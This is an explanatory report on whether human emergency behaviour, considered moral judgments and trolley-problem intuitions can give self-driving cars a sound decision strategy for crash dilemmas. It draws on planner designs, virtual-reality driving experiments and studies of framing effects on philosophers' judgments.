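# Can human moral reasoning tell self-driving cars how to act when lives are at risk?

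## What is the argument, and what does a self-driving car have to decide?

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, drives itself without human supervision. Such cars already carry passengers in several cities, and those of the American company Waymo have driven more than 200 million miles on their own, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). They will still crash occasionally, however good their sensors become. For example, a car boxed in at a red light cannot avoid a truck whose driver is looking elsewhere. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the car does when a collision is coming and people's lives depend on which way it turns. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone is in a position to decide this.

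Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives an example, adapted from one by the psychologist Gary Marcus. An autonomous car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus coming the other way suddenly veers into its lane. Three paths are open:

- The car can veer left and go off the bridge. That guarantees a severe crash, but one that involves no other vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles.
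- It can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, nobody crashes. The bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and if it stays where it is the two vehicles catch each other at the corner, a kind of impact that tends to injure people worse than a full frontal one.

Going off the bridge endangers only the people in the car, while the other two paths endanger people in both vehicles. Goodall then asks whether it matters if the bus is empty, or has one passenger or three, or if the passengers are children. A crash dilemma is a situation like this, in which every available action is likely to harm someone and the choice of action affects who is harmed.

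### How the software picks a path

The car uses the same process in the emergency on the bridge as it does when it changes lanes. Its sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) locate nearby objects, and software predicts where each will go in the next few seconds. A program called a trajectory planner then compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest "cost", a number that a formula assigns to each path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, energy use, safety and the probability of a collision as the usual factors in this number.

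Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner with publicly available code in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. The planner first generates many candidate paths. For each path and each person or vehicle nearby, it calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, which is rated from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether the other party is in a vehicle, on foot or on a bicycle. The designers deliberately left out age and gender.

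Next, the planner rules out any path whose risk exceeds a set limit, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, the car stays behind them. For each remaining path, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time. The car follows the path with the lowest total for one short time step, then the planner repeats the whole calculation. If every path exceeds the limit, as would probably happen on the bridge, the planner ignores comfort and time and ranks the paths on risk alone.

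This procedure always returns an answer, because some path always has the lowest cost, and a rule breaks any ties. The answer depends on whose risk the formula counts and how heavily. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios with different risk formulas. One version counted only the danger to the automated car itself. Another averaged that with the danger as it looked from the position of the other road users. Switching from the first formula to the second raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk cost of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how unsure other drivers were of its next move, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets. But the finding that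 changing one term shifts danger from some people to others hardly depends on the exact percentages. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that weighing safety, speed and ethics against each other is at present mostly up to the designer.

Engineers used to write such preferences by hand, but commercial systems increasingly learn them. In *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a research system, a trained scorer rates every path in a large fixed collection on measures such as resemblance to human driving, safety and respect for traffic rules, and the car takes the path with the highest score. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large trained model in its cars predicts what others will do and generates the car's path, and a separate layer of software checks that path before the car follows it. The model is trained partly in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties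 for its actions. Tesla went further and replaced its older, hand-built program with a single trained network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a reason from Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy: "codifying human values was really difficult."

A network of that kind may not contain a list of paths with a score for each, and its engineers may never have written down how bad it is to hit a bus. The car will still do something on the bridge, and what it does follows from the examples and rewards its makers chose before it went on the road.

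A human driver on the same bridge would have about a second to react and would probably just wrench the wheel. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said in an interview posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that a driver in a crash acts on reflex, whereas programming a car's response is "pre-scripting the accident." In an article on the same site, Lin adds that people may forgive a driver's bad split-second choice, but that programmers "do have the time to get it right" and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. Their choices also affect more crashes than one driver's swerve, because the same software runs in every car of a fleet. Whoever sets the cost formula or the training decides how thousands of cars will act in similar situations. That decision is therefore a policy, which this report will call a decision strategy: a rule or procedure,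 fixed before the event, that maps situations to actions.

### The trolley problem

Discussions of what the strategy should be nearly always start from a puzzle older than the technology. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto one of two tracks, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the thought of framing the innocent man.

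Foot, an English philosopher, explained the difference with two kinds of duty. Negative duties forbid harming people, and positive duties require helping them. The driver will injure someone either way, so the conflict is between two negative duties, and it makes sense to do the least harm. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

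Lillehammer's *The Trolley Problem* recounts how the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in a 1976 article and later made it harder. Two cases, both in Thomson's own *The Trolley Problem* (1985), have become standard. In Switch, a passer-by sees a trolley running towards five people and can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Thomson thought it permissible to throw the switch. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

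Foot's explanation has trouble with Switch. A passer-by who does nothing injures nobody and only fails to help five people, so a strict priority for negative duties would forbid throwing the switch. Thomson proposed instead that a person may redirect an existing threat from more people onto fewer, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he survives, but turning a trolley onto another track does not violate anyone's. Thomson admitted that she did not see clearly why morality should include this particular exemption. Lillehammer reports that she later came to deny that the passer-by may throw the switch at all.

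The puzzle bears on cars because it is about rules. The rule "save the greater number" matches what most people say about the tram driver but contradicts what they say about the footbridge, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule that accounts for both. They divide along the lines of three families of moral theory. Under consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best results overall. Under deontology, some acts, such as using a person as a tool, are wrong even when they would bring better results. Under contractualism, an act is right if it follows principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

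### The argument from human difficulty

Put together, these materials yield an argument that machines cannot be given a sound strategy for life-and-death choices because humans lack one:

1. An autonomous vehicle needs a decision strategy for crash dilemmas, fixed before they occur.
2. A sound strategy would have to come from one of four sources: what people do in emergencies, what they judge when they have time to consider, moral theory, or the pooled opinions of many people.
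3. What people do cannot supply it, because drivers in an emergency act by reflex.
4. Considered judgment cannot supply it, because people's verdicts on life-and-death cases are unstable and do not fit together.
5. Moral theory cannot supply it, because the theories conflict and there is no agreed way to choose among them.
6. Pooled opinion cannot supply it, because people disagree, and because a majority can be wrong.
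7. So nothing can supply a sound strategy for crash dilemmas.

Writers tend to assert one or two of these steps and leave the rest unstated. Goodall comes closest to stating the whole argument. He concludes that there is no obvious way to put human morals into software, and quotes the philosopher Anthony Beavers, who wrote that two thousand years of moral philosophy have produced "no consensus on how to determine moral right and wrong." *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes crash choices as ones that mathematics can rank but moral philosophy has never conclusively resolved. Part of the difficulty is that machines need precise instructions. A person can use common sense to fill the gaps in a vague precept, but Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that a machine needs them filled beforehand: "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for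 people, for machines we need algorithms."

The plainest popular version of the argument appears in an article in The Conversation. Its author writes that it is unrealistic to expect a car to make an ethical decision that even the most moral human being would not have time to make. This supports only the premise about reflexes, and Lin's point was that programmers don't face the driver's lack of time. The author also holds that a car could make moral decisions only if it had general AI, and that this is decades away. The numbered argument does not depend on that forecast, because if people have no sound strategy to give a car, making the car more intelligent does not help them provide one.

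The seventh step follows from the first six, so a critic has to find fault with one of those six. The second step assumes more than its plain wording suggests. It assumes that there are no sources besides the four, and that one of them must be sufficient on its own.

### What "sound" could mean

Much also depends on what "sound" means, which the argument leaves vague. A sound strategy might be one that picks the morally right action, whatever anyone thinks of it. It might be one that its makers could justify to everyone it puts at risk, both the people on the bus and the people in the car. Or it might be one that the law allows and the public accepts.

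A strategy can be morally correct, accepted, or justifiable to the people it affects without being all three. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a speed limit implicitly trades people's safety against the flow of traffic. Drivers and courts accept such limits, and a town could probably justify its own to the people who live along the road, though nobody has shown that the limit is morally correct. Buyers might well prefer a car that protects its own passengers whatever the risk to others, and a country's law might permit it, but it would be much harder to justify to a cyclist. Conflict among moral theories counts most directly against a claim to have found the correct strategy. It counts against acceptance only if people who hold different theories also refuse to live under a common rule.

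People who find the argument persuasive, or at least think the problem is as hard as it suggests, draw very different conclusions. Some conclude that such machines should not act alone. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), which is about AI in general, gives as one reason against full autonomy that machines will face ethical dilemmas on which humans have no consensus. A milder conclusion is that the car should brake by default. Goodall would have it "brake and evade" wherever its rules don't cover the situation or contradict each other, and the article in The Conversation likewise favours avoiding crashes where possible and otherwise reducing the speed of impact.

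Others would have cars learn the moral judgments that people cannot spell out. *The Ethical Decision Head* proposes training cars on human feedback about which actions are better. According to Teslarati, Tesla's Elluswamy says that cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, such as whether to cross briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and that they learn human values by training on human driving.

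Geisslinger and colleagues prefer to manage risk. Following an expert group of the European Commission, they treat a dilemma as an extreme case of what a car's planner does routinely, which is distribute small chances of harm. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, manufacturers would similarly say that they are programming cars to be safe, not really programming trolley problems.

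The remaining proposal is to decide the matter through a public process. Goodall wants developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists to agree on standards that are open to inspection, so that no manufacturer can quietly give its own customers extra protection.

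## How do human drivers decide in an emergency?

If drivers facing a crash reliably did something sensible, engineers could program self-driving cars to copy it. According to the argument from human difficulty, they don't, because drivers in an emergency act by reflex. The arithmetic of stopping a car gives the claim about reflexes a good deal of support.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, recognise it and get a foot onto the brake travels about 21 metres before the car begins to slow. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by roughly 8 metres per second every second, so the braking distance is 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres, and the total stopping distance is about 33 metres. If a child runs out 25 metres ahead, the driver brakes for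 only the last 4 metres and hits the child at about 40 km/h. A machine that reacted in half a second would stop about 6 metres before reaching the child.

Noticing that something is wrong takes up most of the driver's time in an emergency, which leaves too little for choosing between manoeuvres, a much slower process. Goodall cites guidance from American highway officials that a driver at 100 km/h needs 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds, to understand an unusual situation and make a complicated response, such as changing lanes before a toll booth. Goodall adds that drivers see only a narrow cone of the road and have little experience of handling a car at its limits. This matters because at highway speed, braking and swerving together is often better than braking alone.

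### What drivers do before a crash

*Crashing Left vs. Right* examines 96 crashes on the left side of volunteers' cars, recorded during a large American study of everyday driving. In a third of them, the driver braked until the car skidded. In 26 percent, the driver braked and steered right, away from the impact, and in another 26 percent the driver did not react at all. This fits earlier research, cited in *Age Differences in Occupant Motion during Simulated In-Vehicle Swerving Maneuvers*, in which about 80 percent of drivers made some evasive manoeuvre before a crash. Many of the 96 crashes began with a left turn at an intersection or an animal on the road. Such events seldom offer a choice between victims, so they provide little evidence about whom a driver would rather hit.

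*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes an experiment with 32 drivers that comes closer to a crash dilemma. The drivers had 2 seconds, in poor visibility, to react to five pedestrians in their path. Some could steer towards a single pedestrian instead, and 43 percent of them did. Others had a clear way past, but only 62.5 percent of them missed the five. The rest are unlikely to have preferred hitting five people to hitting nobody. Eye-tracking suggests that drivers glanced to the sides less during the critical moments, so they may never have noticed the way out. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat the 43 percent as a moral verdict, because some of the drivers who hit five people rather than one had probably not made a choice.

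### Driving experiments in virtual reality

Drivers' choices show a pattern when they have a little more time. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear headsets and drive a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle emerged from fog in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The obstacles came from a set of 17 that included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had either 4 seconds or 1 second to choose a lane with the arrow keys, and they could not brake.

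The researchers then tried to predict the choices by giving each obstacle a single number, its "value of life". The difference between two obstacles' numbers determines the odds that a participant spares one and hits the other. With 4 seconds to decide, a boy's value was 2.76 and a man's was 2.12. The logistic formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.64)) converts the difference of 0.64 into a 65.5 percent chance of sparing the boy. When the researchers tested the model on 4-second choices they had held back, it predicted 91.6 percent correctly. But a simpler version, with one number for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people, groups), predicted 91.2 percent correctly. The data therefore give good support for ranking people above animals and animals above objects, but hardly any for ranking one person above another.

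With 1 second, the model's accuracy dropped to 80.8 percent. Participants also made more clear mistakes, hitting an obstacle when the other lane was empty 12.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent with 4 seconds. Mistakes at that rate would explain most of the lost accuracy, so people's preferences may have stayed the same, but Sütfeld and colleagues say their data cannot show whether they did. They point out that drivers usually get less than a second, and that the participants knew a choice was coming. They think an algorithm can choose much better than a person under this kind of pressure.

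Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar set-up at the same German university, always giving participants 4 seconds to decide. (Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's welfare equally and favours the greatest total.) When 189 participants had to hit either one adult or a group of two, four or six, no more than 12 hit the group in any of the three trials. Most spared children over adults, and adults over the elderly. Most also drove onto a sidewalk and hit one person there to save a larger group in the street. German law punishes driving on the sidewalk to keep pedestrians safe there, and the researchers had expected this to deter participants more than it did.

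In another part of the experiment, the participants' own virtual lives were at stake. One lane led over a cliff and the other into a group of two to seven adults. The rule that best fitted the results was that people sacrificed themselves once the group reached five. Faulhaber and colleagues write that about half the participants were willing to die to save one other person, although the smallest group in these trials was two.

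Real drivers may not be this selfless, since nobody in the headset was in danger. Some participants said afterwards that the car, which moved at 36 km/h, seemed too slow to kill anyone, and that they had driven into the group to stop before the cliff. Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one with 15 participants in which nobody sacrificed themselves, and another with 60 in which most choices were self-sacrificing, especially when time was short. Experimenters can't put drivers' lives at real risk to find out which result is right. Recorded crashes don't settle the question either, because steering away from an impact protects the driver and may also protect the other party.

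The missing brake pedal is also a problem. By the same arithmetic as before, a driver travelling at 36 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction time stops in about 21 metres. The participants could see the obstacle from at least 40 metres away, so with a working brake they would have stopped in time and faced no dilemma. The experiments gave people time to think but didn't let them brake, which is what anyone with that time would do. Their results are therefore better evidence of quick moral judgment than of emergency driving.

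### Do people do what they say they would?

Nobody can get hurt in virtual reality, so the choices people make there may amount to saying what they would do. Researchers have compared what people say with what they do in several ways, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the case. One experiment in Pucci and Gagliardi's review used Footbridge, the case of shoving a man into the trolley's path. Of the people who read about it, 20 percent thought the shove acceptable and 10 percent said they would do it, but 70 percent of those who stood on a virtual footbridge pushed. In the two experiments on traffic dilemmas in *How does the method change what we measure?*, however, people made much the same choices in a virtual car as they did when reading a description.

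Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, went further and made the harm look real. They led students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. When a 20-second timer ran out, the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. (No mouse actually received a shock.) Only 16 percent of the 192 students did not press the button. Of 83 others who only read about the set-up, 34 percent said they would not press it. The 192 had also answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those answers predicted how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them, but not whether they pressed the button.

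This evidence calls for caution because the victims were mice and the students were, on average, about 55 percent sure that no shock would come. The sample may also have been too small to detect a weak link. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) put the chance of detecting a link at 80 percent if it was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, so they could easily have missed a weaker one.

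Later work suggests that a link exists. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) used people instead of the mice. Each of 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or give it to a third person instead, and this time answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest." In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), the stakes were other people's one-dollar bonuses, and the 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley cases four or five years before. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real money. When Dickinson looked only at cases where somebody lost out whatever the participant did, the difference shrank to 7 points, which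 could be chance.

In the shock experiments, participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. This concern hardly comes up for individual drivers, who are unlikely to face two crash dilemmas in a lifetime. But a manufacturer's software might handle many, and a fixed rule would put the harm on the same kind of person every time.

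### Why the law excuses a reflex

According to Sütfeld and colleagues, people seldom blame a driver for a bad choice in a crash because the driver had only a fraction of a second to decide and did not know everything about the situation. Courts in many common-law countries call this leniency the sudden emergency doctrine. A driver who meets an unexpected danger without having caused it has to act only as a reasonable person would in the same emergency, which may include making a choice that looks wrong in hindsight. The doctrine doesn't protect drivers who created the danger, for instance by speeding, and courts often refuse it to those who should have seen the danger coming. Some American states have dropped it as a separate rule because ordinary negligence law already takes the circumstances into account.

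Programmers can't use this excuse because, as Lin pointed out, they have time to get the decision right. Manufacturers can also expect such emergencies. Sütfeld and colleagues observe that a situation too rare for any one driver to prepare for becomes highly probable across a whole fleet. The second reason for leniency partly applies to programmers, since they cannot know who will be on the road that day, and the car's sensors and predictions will sometimes be wrong. That is a fair defence for misjudging a particular crash, but it does not excuse having no policy for crashes at all.

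Even if programmers could claim the excuse, it would not help them much in deciding how a car should act. Drivers who are excused don't deserve blame, but they may still have steered the wrong way.

### What engineers can learn from drivers

The argument from human difficulty seems right that human conduct cannot supply a sound strategy, but reflexes are only part of the reason. Given 4 seconds, people choose fairly consistently, and Sütfeld and colleagues propose building that pattern into cars. They argue that simple value-of-life models are viable because they approximate human decisions well. Faulhaber and colleagues are more cautious about their own findings. They warn that making machines mimic people to win over customers may commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what ought to happen from what does happen. For example, most of their 189 volunteers, driving in a simulator,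 hit a pedestrian on the sidewalk to save three people in the road. If a real car did the same, the pedestrian could reasonably ask for a justification, and the volunteers' choices would not provide one.

If people call it wrong to push the man off the footbridge but push him anyway, an engineer who wants to follow human morality has to choose between their judgement and their behaviour. A record of what people did cannot settle that choice. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) argue that moral reasoning is worth studying whether or not behaviour matches it.

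Knowing how drivers behave in emergencies is still useful for other purposes. A trajectory planner has to predict what the people around the car will do, and it helps to know that a driver about to crash may skid, swerve away or do nothing. This behavior is also a reason to be careful with cars that learn by imitating human drivers. These cars can learn a lot from people in ordinary traffic, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, but one that copied them faithfully in the last second before a crash would sometimes fail to brake.

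## Are people's judgments more reliable when they have time to think?

Engineers, unlike drivers in an emergency, have time to think about what a car should do. They could picture the bus veering across the bridge and write down which path seems right. Philosophers do something similar, called the method of cases. They describe a situation, judge what it would be right to do, and treat that judgment as evidence for or against a general principle. Foot introduced the tram driver this way, and Thomson the man on the footbridge. A case intuition is an immediate judgment that an act in one described case is right or wrong.

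According to the argument from human difficulty, such judgments are unstable and inconsistent with each other. A judgment is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. Psychologists test for instability by varying how they present a case. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) uses "framing effects" to mean changes in people's moral intuitions caused by morally irrelevant differences in presentation.

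### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The philosophers might have answered too quickly, or few of them might have known the subject well, so the same researchers ran a second experiment that gave philosophers a better chance of resisting the effect. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

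Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. One case was always Switch. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the path of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and the victim falls into the boxcar's path. Half the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

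Participants who read Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. Those who had just read Push or Drop gave it 4.2, on the bad side. Order therefore also affected how many people saw a moral difference between the two cases, a difference philosophers have spent decades trying to explain. The table shows the percentage who rated both cases the same.

| Cases and participants | Switch read first | Switch read second |
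|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, everyone | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, everyone | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Specialists in ethics seem to have been more susceptible than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, and the difference could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that specialising in ethics gave no visible protection.

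The participants also read about a disaster expected to kill several hundred people. In one version, a disease threatens 800. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, and Program A can also be described as letting 600 die. When the first such problem they read was worded in terms of people who would "die", 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky program, compared with 32 percent when it was worded in terms of people who would "be saved". The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

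These answers might be defensible if people took "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option look better than it is. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in both problems. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards the ones people typically gave under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had served as an anchor.

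Reflection did not measurably reduce the effect of order or wording on people's judgments. Philosophers who said they were familiar with the cases, or expert on them, were not measurably less affected either. For trolley problems, 77 percent of philosophers reported familiarity and 20 percent claimed expertise. Reflection did make people more likely to judge their two trolley cases differently. Of those told to reflect, 39 percent rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others.

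Some judgments in the experiment were fairly stable. The average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, so people think shoving the hiker is bad in either order. Order also had no clear effect on philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. In 2012, 62 percent of philosophers had endorsed it after reading Switch first and 46 percent after the reverse order, but in 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The choice of cases did affect their view of another principle, about harming people face to face. Views on general principles may therefore be more stable than verdicts on cases, though they can still change.

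### Are experts any better?

Some philosophers think they can ignore the public's hunches about trolley problems, just as physicists don't worry about the public's wrong hunches about physics. This argument is called the expertise defence. If it worked, a manufacturer could ask a panel of ethicists to judge a set of crash dilemmas and program its cars accordingly.

*On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022), a survey of the evidence, distinguishes two possible meanings of expertise. Experts might make far better judgments than laypeople across the board, as chess masters do. An average club player beats an international master in fewer than one game in a hundred. But philosophers' verdicts on well-known cases are close to everyone else's. Ethicists also don't get the quick feedback on their verdicts about cases like Switch that chess players get on bad moves. A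 study of philosophy students over three and a half years, described in Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?*, suggests that what they learn is the standard interpretation of particular cases.

Experts might instead share the public's intuitions but resist distractions better. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this on ethicists and laypeople in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, using five scenarios that each had two framings. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a lone fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers "being saved", others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording significantly shifted laypeople's answers but not the ethicists'. However, ethicists were swayed by the framing in a version of the disease problem,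 and over all five scenarios the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. Horvath and Wiegmann call the ethicists' success with the shark "cold comfort", because nobody could have predicted which framings they would resist.

*Philosophical expertise under the microscope* is more hopeful. It argues that researchers should look for particular skills in particular areas of philosophy instead of accepting or rejecting expertise as a whole. That seems right, but a manufacturer would need evidence of skill at judging crashes, and skill at judging trolley cases might not be enough. Kilov points out in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that experts often cannot transfer their skill even to fields that seem similar.

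The philosophy journal Synthese published a critique of the experiments on order and a reply to it. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the results odd because philosophers have known and taught these cases for years, and so should have reported the view they already held, whatever the order. Perhaps those who shifted had no settled view. If so, the experiments did not measure what the American philosopher John Rawls called considered judgments, which a person holds with confidence and sticks to over time. Rini also notes that most philosophers in the earlier experiment did not shift. In *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, Buckwalter objects that Rini gives no evidence that philosophers would report old answers.

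In the 2015 experiment, philosophers reported whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand, which partly addresses the point. The 40 percent who said they had one about trolley problems were as influenced by the order of the cases as the rest. This is not conclusive, since few professionals like to admit that their opinions are unstable. But even if some of philosophers' judgments are stable, that doesn't help much if they cannot tell which ones.

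Rawls's conditions also raise a problem for relying on considered judgments about crashes. According to Rini, Rawls limits considered judgments to cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life. A crash dilemma is difficult by definition, and most people will never face one.

In the other critique, *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood warn that the same argument would lead people to distrust their memory and perception, since order affects those too. They add that reading one case may teach people something relevant to the next. Schwitzgebel has answered that specialists are unlikely to have learned much about trolleys during a short questionnaire, and that the worry depends on how large and how common the effects are. A difference of 20 or 30 percentage points is large.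 A driver who misjudges a distance can also measure it afterwards, but there is no similar way to check a verdict on Switch.

### The trolley problem as a paradox

The other complaint, that people's verdicts do not fit together, would matter even if every verdict were perfectly stable. Philosophers who distrust case intuitions present the trolley problem as a paradox made of six statements, each of which looks acceptable:

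1. It is permissible to sacrifice one person for several in cases like Switch.
2. It is not permissible in cases like Footbridge.
3. So the two groups of cases differ in what is permissible.
4. The two groups do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If they do not differ in any way that matters morally, then what is permissible in one is permissible in the other.
6. So the two groups do not differ in what is permissible.

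The third and sixth statements contradict each other, so we must reject at least one of the others. The fifth is hard to deny, so the candidates are the verdicts on the cases (1 and 2) and the impression that the cases are alike (4).

An optimist rejects the fourth statement and holds that people's intuitions respond to a real moral difference that nobody has yet managed to state. The optimist has to find a principle that predicts the intuitions and then show that it is plausible in its own right, because a principle could fit the verdicts perfectly and still be worthless. If people allowed the sacrifice only when the victim had red hair, for example, it would be sensible to distrust their verdicts, since hair colour obviously doesn't matter.

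Finding a principle that explains the verdict on Footbridge would be useful for self-driving cars, because the principle would probably apply on the road too. For instance, if the doctrine of double effect were vindicated, a car would need a stronger reason to use one vehicle as a buffer to protect others than to hit that vehicle while swerving away from the others. An engineer could not copy the verdict itself into a planner, because traffic differs from trolley cases in many ways, including the role of risk.

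The pessimist gives up the first two statements instead, holding that intuitions about these cases respond erratically to things that do not matter, so there is no hidden principle to find. One reason for pessimism is that every proposed principle has faced counterexamples. Another is the American psychologist Joshua Greene's finding about a variant called Trapdoor. Most people say it is wrong to shove the man off the footbridge, but most accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor worked by a switch. Either way, he dies because someone used his body to stop the trolley. Thomson's account cannot distinguish the two cases, because opening a trapdoor under someone violates his rights just as pushing him does.

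Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw a smaller gap. On average they rated Drop 4.5, which is on the bad side of neutral but well below Push at 5.3. The results are compatible, because these participants were rating how good or bad the act was, and people may call an act permissible and still think it rather bad. In both studies, changing the mechanism made the killing seem more acceptable, and it is hard to think of a good reason why it should.

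The pessimist then argues that crash dilemmas closely resemble trolley cases, so if intuitions about trolleys are misleading, intuitions about crashes probably are too. On this view, people who design a car's decision strategy should discount those intuitions and start from more general judgments, such as that it is worse to kill someone than to injure them. In the usual method in ethics, which Rawls named reflective equilibrium, people start with judgments at every level, from particular cases to abstract principles, and adjust whichever fit badly until the whole set is coherent. The pessimist departs from this method by giving judgments about particular crashes little or no weight.

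Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, is the best-known defender of the opposite approach. Horvath argues that many philosophers support their verdicts with reasons, but names Kamm as a clear example of one who relies on intuitions. Kamm compares many closely related cases to find the principle behind people's responses, but accepts that the principle must also express some plausible value. The pessimist agrees with this requirement but disagrees with Kamm about whether any principle is likely to meet it.

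The experiments give Kamm some support. People's verdict on Push barely changes with the order of the cases, and those who reflect are more likely to distinguish the two cases they are given, which suggests that the distinction doesn't come from inattention. But engineers have nothing to program until someone identifies the principle, so the pessimist's advice is reasonable for now, even if Kamm turns out to be right.

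The advice to discard the intuitions about both cases also doesn't settle when a car may endanger one person to save several. Greene discards only the intuition about Footbridge, so he still has a case for saving the greater number. Someone who discards both intuitions has no verdict on either case.

### Two objections to the pessimist

The trouble may lie in the artificial simplicity of trolley cases. Perhaps people would judge a crash better if they knew everything about it, such as the speeds, the weather and who had right of way. The pessimist has three answers:

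- Nobody has shown that simplicity is what leads people astray.
- Researchers who ask the public about crashes tend to simplify them as well, as the makers of the Moral Machine survey did.
- The details missing from trolley cases are mostly risks and the reactions of other people, which are hard to reason about.

The disease problem supports the last answer. It requires people to understand only a one-in-four chance, yet a change of wording moved philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points. Trajectory planners use such probabilities all the time. Engineers who ask whether a car should take a certain path may get different answers depending on whether they say that it "saves" three people out of four or that one of the four "dies".

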